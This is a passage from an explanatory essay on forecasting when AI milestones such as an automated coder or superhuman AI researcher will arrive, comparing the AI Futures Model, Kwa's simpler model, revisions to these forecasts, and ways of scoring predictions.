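If the chance of such a war were 2% a year, it would be about 10% over five years. A 10% chance of an 18-month delay makes the average forecast date less than two months later. The median would hardly move either, but the late end of the range should extend further.

| Event | First capability | Public release | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
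| 14-day wait before using new models in research | Days later | Days later | Almost no change |
| Temporary cap on pretraining loss | Later, mostly for milestones due during the cap | Later | Little change at first, since existing models can still spread |
| Audits and failed safety tests | Almost no change | Weeks or months later | Slightly later |
| Export controls on chips | Later in China | Later for Chinese models | Later where chips are scarce |
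| Fall in investment | Later, after about two years | Later, after about two years | Sooner or later, depending on prices |
| War that stops chip deliveries for two years | More than a year later | Later | Later, almost immediately |

### How institutions affect the date

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, their main example, AI may greatly speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Amodei, by contrast, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

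Suppose it takes four years to find a promising drug and eight to test and approve it. AI that could find one instantly would cut the total from 12 years to eight, and even better AI couldn't cut it further unless testing changed. If reform might or might not shorten testing to four years, that uncertainty would affect the date of the cure far more than a one-year error in forecasting when the AI arrives.

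Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as open to change. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators might work differently. Institutions have moved quickly before. In 2020, developers produced and tested COVID-19 vaccines, and regulators authorised them, in less than a year. A forecaster who adds the usual delay to the date of a capability may therefore predict too late a date, particularly when the benefit is obvious and urgent.

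This view has little bearing on milestones defined by what AI can do. Time horizons and benchmark scores don't depend on hospitals or courts, and neither does high-level machine intelligence, which forecasters define by feasibility. The only institution the automated coder depends on is the AI company itself, which has the tools, the expertise and a strong reason to change quickly, so allowing a few months for that change is probably enough. Research feedback can also continue inside such companies while the rest of the economy is still adapting, so slow institutions elsewhere are a poor reason to expect slow progress in AI itself.

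For milestones that require people to use AI, such as replacing most of the workers in an occupation or raising economic growth to 30% a year, the date probably depends more on institutions than on further improvements in AI. Two hospitals with the same AI could easily start relying on it ten years apart. Forecasts of these milestones therefore need evidence about how fast the industries involved have adopted earlier technologies, what the law requires and who could block the change.

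## Combining the parts into a dated forecast and scoring it

A forecaster who has worked through these steps has a slope with an error range, an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and allowances for discoveries, politics and shocks. The forecaster can then divide the future into a few cases, give each a weight, and estimate the chance of arrival in each. This is more informative than putting the best guess for each part into one calculation, which gives a single date without showing which guess it depends on most.

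### A forecast made of three cases

If the weights *w* add up to 1, the chance that a capability arrives by year *t* is

$$P(T \le t) = \sum_i w_i \, P(T \le t \mid \text{case } i)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Case | Weight | Chance of arrival by 2030 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research feedback speeds progress up | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The trend continues | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
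| Compute growth slows | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.50 |

Moving 0.1 of weight from the last case to the first raises the total to 0.58. Raising the chance in the middle case from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.04. With these numbers, arguing about which case holds is more useful than refining the trend.

The forecaster can also calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which case is true. The capability has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, so the variance of that outcome is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The chances in the three cases differ from the average by 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the variance between cases is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.4², or 0.096. That is about 38% of the total. The other 62% would remain even if the forecaster knew which case was true.

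Someone who thought the chance was 50% in every case would publish the same total. News about data centres would change the first forecast a lot but wouldn't change the second at all, so a forecaster should publish the table with the total.

The chance of meeting any other requirement should be estimated separately for each case. Suppose the capability also needs a new method, and the chance of having it by 2030 is 0.9 with research feedback, 0.7 on trend and 0.6 if compute slows. Multiplying within each case and then combining the cases gives 0.40. Multiplying the overall 0.50 by the average chance of having the method gives 0.37, which is too low because faster research makes both more likely.

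### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project forecasts with simulations instead of a few named cases. Its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has 33 parameters. Each simulation draws a new value for every parameter and then projects AI progress. The forecast is the spread of arrival dates across the simulations. The forecasters based some parameter values on data and chose the rest by intuition.

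The first of the simulation's three stages ends when an automated coder arrives. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the model calculates when a leading company will have that much. It accounts for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI's help with research.

The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage covers how quickly AI then improves itself. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last instead.

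One parameter in the first stage determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. The project thinks the doublings should get easier. Its argument is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. If an automated coder is 12 doublings away and the next doubling takes four months, the wait is:

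| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.4 years |
| The same | 4 years |
| 10% longer | 7.1 years |

A few years of noisy data can't reliably distinguish between these rows. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, this parameter alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely.

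Daniel Kokotajlo tried a similar change with his own settings in December 2025. The model gave 2029 for the automated coder if doublings got easier and 2034 if they didn't. Also using the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, moved the 2034 date to 2030. His median therefore depended heavily on a judgement about the shape of one curve.

### The dispute over the earlier model

The project had already been through an argument about such a curve. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. A quantitative model accompanied the story and estimated when a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, would arrive. In one version of it, the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. The total time for infinitely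 many doublings is then

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

A critic who reviewed the model's code that summer pointed out that this curve reaches any target within 45 months, wherever it starts. When someone tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date in the simulation was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% figure with no allowance for error.

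The critic then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. The forecast had other problems. The forecasters had fitted a trend to a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the simulation instead used dates they had chosen by judgement. A graph they had shared widely did not come from the model.

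Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points, promised corrections and paid the critic a $500 reward. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a forecaster can't leave out important factors just because nobody has data on them, and that transparent guesses are better than hidden ones. A revised version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, and still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%.

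The critic was right about the curve, and Kwa's result shows that the new model still had the same problem. But Kokotajlo and Lifland were right that leaving out feedback from AI research would also have been a guess, and by late 2026 that guess would have looked poor.

The new model did fix a different error, which the project itself had found. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so AI that doubled research effort would have doubled the pace of progress forever. With Lifland's median parameters, switching models moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from AI speeding up research less before that milestone in the new model. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and new parameter estimates each added about a year.

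### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and research taste. It has two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln CS - \ln E_{50})\big)$$

*S* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The model applies Amdahl's law and assumes that AI does its tasks instantly. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when *f* is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour.

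In the second equation, σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections, *CS* is effective compute, and *E*₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks. *v* determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/*v* is 3, effective compute must grow 20-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%, and about a millionfold to raise it from 50% to 99%.

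Kwa assumes that efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that constant rate, a millionfold increase takes 5.4 years. If AI could do half of the tasks in January 2026, it would reach 99% in mid-2031. If it could do only a quarter, it would reach 99% about 15 months later. In the full model, research speeds up, which makes the date earlier, but compute growth slows after 2029 and new ideas get harder to find, which makes it later. Its median date for 99% automation is mid- to late 2032.

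The date depends most on *v* and β. The relative weight of labour and compute matters much less, because both grow quickly in the model. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the median is 2034. The date falls after 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

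Three assumptions make the simpler model's forecast more cautious: horizons never accelerate by themselves, AI never automates all of the work, and people can't avoid bottlenecks by doing more of the tasks AI is good at. A fourth assumption, that enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour, has the opposite effect.

Kwa sees the two models' similar dates as a sign that the larger model's conclusions don't depend on its complexity. That is fair, but the agreement is weak evidence that the dates are right. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the smaller model and took many of its parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking around, so if forecasters in this small field share a mistaken belief, both models probably reflect it.

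The smaller model is easier to check as events unfold. It implies that AI multiplies human research labour by 1/(1 − *f*). If automation is 50% in January 2026, 1/*v* is 3, and growth is again constant, that multiplier should reach about three in late 2026 and ten in the summer of 2028. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026 would therefore put the company nearly two years ahead of the model's forecast, while a threefold estimate would match it. Kwa couldn't test the model on earlier years because AI did too little of the research before 2025, so measuring the multiplier is the best test available.

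### How one group's forecast moved

The AI Futures Project has published enough old forecasts for outsiders to track how its views have changed, but the forecasts are easy to misread. *AI 2027* was named for the single most likely year, but the medians were later. Distributions for AI arrival dates usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the peak. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that several newspapers compared the old peak with a new median and so reported a much larger delay than the forecasters had made.

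The following table uses a single milestone, top-expert-dominating AI. The April 2026 dates apply the project's reported shift of about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*; corrections to the model |
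| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with less help from AI in the early years |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; more useful coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, depending on the author | | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. Both had moved their model's date later, Kokotajlo by one year and Lifland by about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes they hadn't found. The following April, the AI Futures Project moved the medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The two forecasters had concluded from METR's enlarged task set and three new AI models that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had assumed.

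In August the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons. It also began extrapolating AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and combined the three forecasts using weights. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, the date would be about a year later.

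All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all of them, and they all extrapolate from the same few years of fast growth. The project's members acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone comes after the automated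 coder, so a comparison with the automated coder dates understates the shift.

They reached the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later.

Keeping the matching simulations is reasonable if the model is sound, but a surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the model, which gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a different account of AI progress, which gave it a 20% chance. Confidence in the model should then fall from 80% to about 44%, which is (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the forecaster should ask what date the alternative implies. Lifland and colleagues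 looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the evidence can't support so large a change. METR studied AI research at one company, which is weak evidence of how soon AI will master fields where data are hard to collect. Anthropic may also have given its more productive researchers extra chips for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. If growth in experimental compute had doubled, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI.

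Tadepalli also doubts the staff's own estimates of how productive they have become. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep current AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, not counting any help they already got from the older model.

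The project was right to move its dates earlier after seeing something it had considered very unlikely. But METR's range for the overall speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3, and the share due to AI was also uncertain. A forecast that a superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 assumes that both values are near the middle of their ranges, so keeping more probability on later years would have been safer.

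### Writing predictions down and scoring them

People can agree on a surprising result and still argue about what it means unless they said beforehand what they expected in each case. For the three cases above, the forecaster could ask whether Anthropic's capability index will rise by at least 36 points in the next year. That threshold is midway between the rise expected at the current pace and the rise expected if the pace doubles again. Suppose the chance of reaching it is 0.7 with research feedback, 0.2 on trend and 0.1 if compute slows. Weighting these by the probability of each case gives an overall chance of 0.32.

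If the index rises that much, the weight on research feedback becomes 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.32, or 0.66. The other weights fall to 0.25 and 0.09, and the chance of arrival by 2030 rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. If the index rises less, the chance falls to about 0.39. Those two forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, average 0.50, the same as today's forecast. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to justify an earlier date should therefore move the date earlier now.

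Tadepalli thinks people's reactions to METR's report were suspiciously asymmetric. However, the forecasters in the table pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026, which is consistent with honest updating. New evidence can also make a forecast less certain. The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but if progress is slower than expected, the dates may spread over more years because compute and staff are likely to grow more slowly later on.

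Scores should reward people for stating what they believe. The Brier score does this for yes-or-no questions:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. Reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, so statisticians call the rule proper. Scoring by the plain distance between *p* and *o* is improper, because the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

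In the three-case example, a forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Knowing which case was true would reduce the expected score by 0.096, to 0.154. That reduction equals the variance between the cases, so the variance measures how much this knowledge would improve the expected score.

The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper and penalizes overconfidence more. Giving a 4% chance to something that happens scores 3.2, compared with 0.7 for giving it a 50% chance. One bad score is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. With dozens of predictions, people can check whether the events a forecaster called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time.

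A forecaster can predict an arrival date by giving a probability for each year, then score each probability in turn. If top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, a forecaster who gave that a 65% chance will get a Brier score of 0.12, and one who gave it 35% will get 0.42. If it doesn't, the first will get 0.42 and the second 0.12.

A forecast of a distant milestone also needs predictions for the next few months, so that people can start checking it early. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction at all, but wishes the company had defined it better and added predictions for the period before it. Without those earlier predictions, nobody could lose confidence in the forecast until shortly before the deadline.

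A written scenario can supply many short-term predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast events moved relative to the scenario. If the scenario had a quantity rising by 20 points in a period and it rose by 13, the pace was 65%. They put the overall pace across the categories of prediction at about 65%, and later raised that estimate to 75%. At a 65% pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

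The result depends on how the scorer averages. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% on the same data. The pace for AI's speed-up of research was far lower than for the rest, partly because the project had since lowered its estimate of the starting level. The story depends on this speed-up more than on any other quantity, so a scorer should report it separately.

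Old versions of a forecast need to stay available, along with their dates, settings and conditions. Until August 2026 the project hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its members had interpreted the question in different ways. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. A later reader who missed that change could mark a forecast wrong because a law slowed AI down, even though the forecast assumed no such slowdown.

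### The record since 2021

Forecasters have badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in some years and overestimated it in others. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley organised a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022. The best model had scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Forecasters expected 13%, and the result was 50%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist manipulated pictures. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Lifland, who had also underestimated the MATH and MMLU scores, moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2060 to 2050.

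In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' models did so in July 2025. The Brier scores are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both very poor. The logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, separate the groups more clearly. Over four AI benchmark questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters' good general record evidently did not make up for knowing less about AI.

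In 2025 the error went the other way. Participants in a survey at the start of that year predicted higher benchmark scores than AI systems reached, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch AI doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much as a result. People who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 had predicted higher scores than those who expected it later. These views don't have to go together, because someone can expect high scores and still believe that benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI does real work. A good record of predicting benchmark scores therefore supports only part of a forecast about jobs.

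Progress in 2026 was then faster than many of the same people expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, ryan_greenblatt, whose fastest scenario hadn't come true by August 2025, raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A forecaster who had responded to 2022 by always predicting slightly faster progress would have done worse in 2025.

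Cotra's January 2026 forecast was specific enough to score. It gave a median time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. If a bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits those numbers, the forecast implies roughly a 6% chance of 60 hours or more, which is about where the latest trend leads. But METR's original tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so the final figure depends on which newer tasks METR uses. A forecast should therefore name a substitute measure in case the first one becomes unreliable.

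### Signs of a badly made forecast

Double counting is easy to miss because each step looks sensible. For example, the AI Futures Model project once calibrated its model as if people alone produced today's progress, although AI was already helping. The simulation then added AI's help again, which made the automated coder arrive too early. The project corrected this in August 2026. A reader can look for the same error by checking which years each slope comes from and whether AI was already speeding up research in those years.

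A forecast is falsely precise when its date is more exact than its inputs justify. Kwa's model gives a date in the second half of 2032, but Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact timing, having thought little about the parameter values. The exact timing of a "February 2027" forecast from filtered simulations also deserves little weight, especially when simpler methods using much of the same evidence give dates up to mid-2028. If a reasonable change to one assumption moves the date by three years, giving the month adds no useful information.

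It is harder to detect when a forecaster has chosen a slope for the date it gives, because there is usually a reasonable argument for that slope. Time horizons have doubled every seven months over one period and every 3.6 months over another, and a forecaster who already expects an early date may find the second period more relevant. Lifland admits he saw the simplified uplift model's output before setting his own parameters for it. The safest practice is to choose the period and the curve before calculating any date, and then to publish the dates that the rejected choices would have given. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's preferred curve gave 2029 for the automated coder, and the alternatives gave 2030 and 2034.
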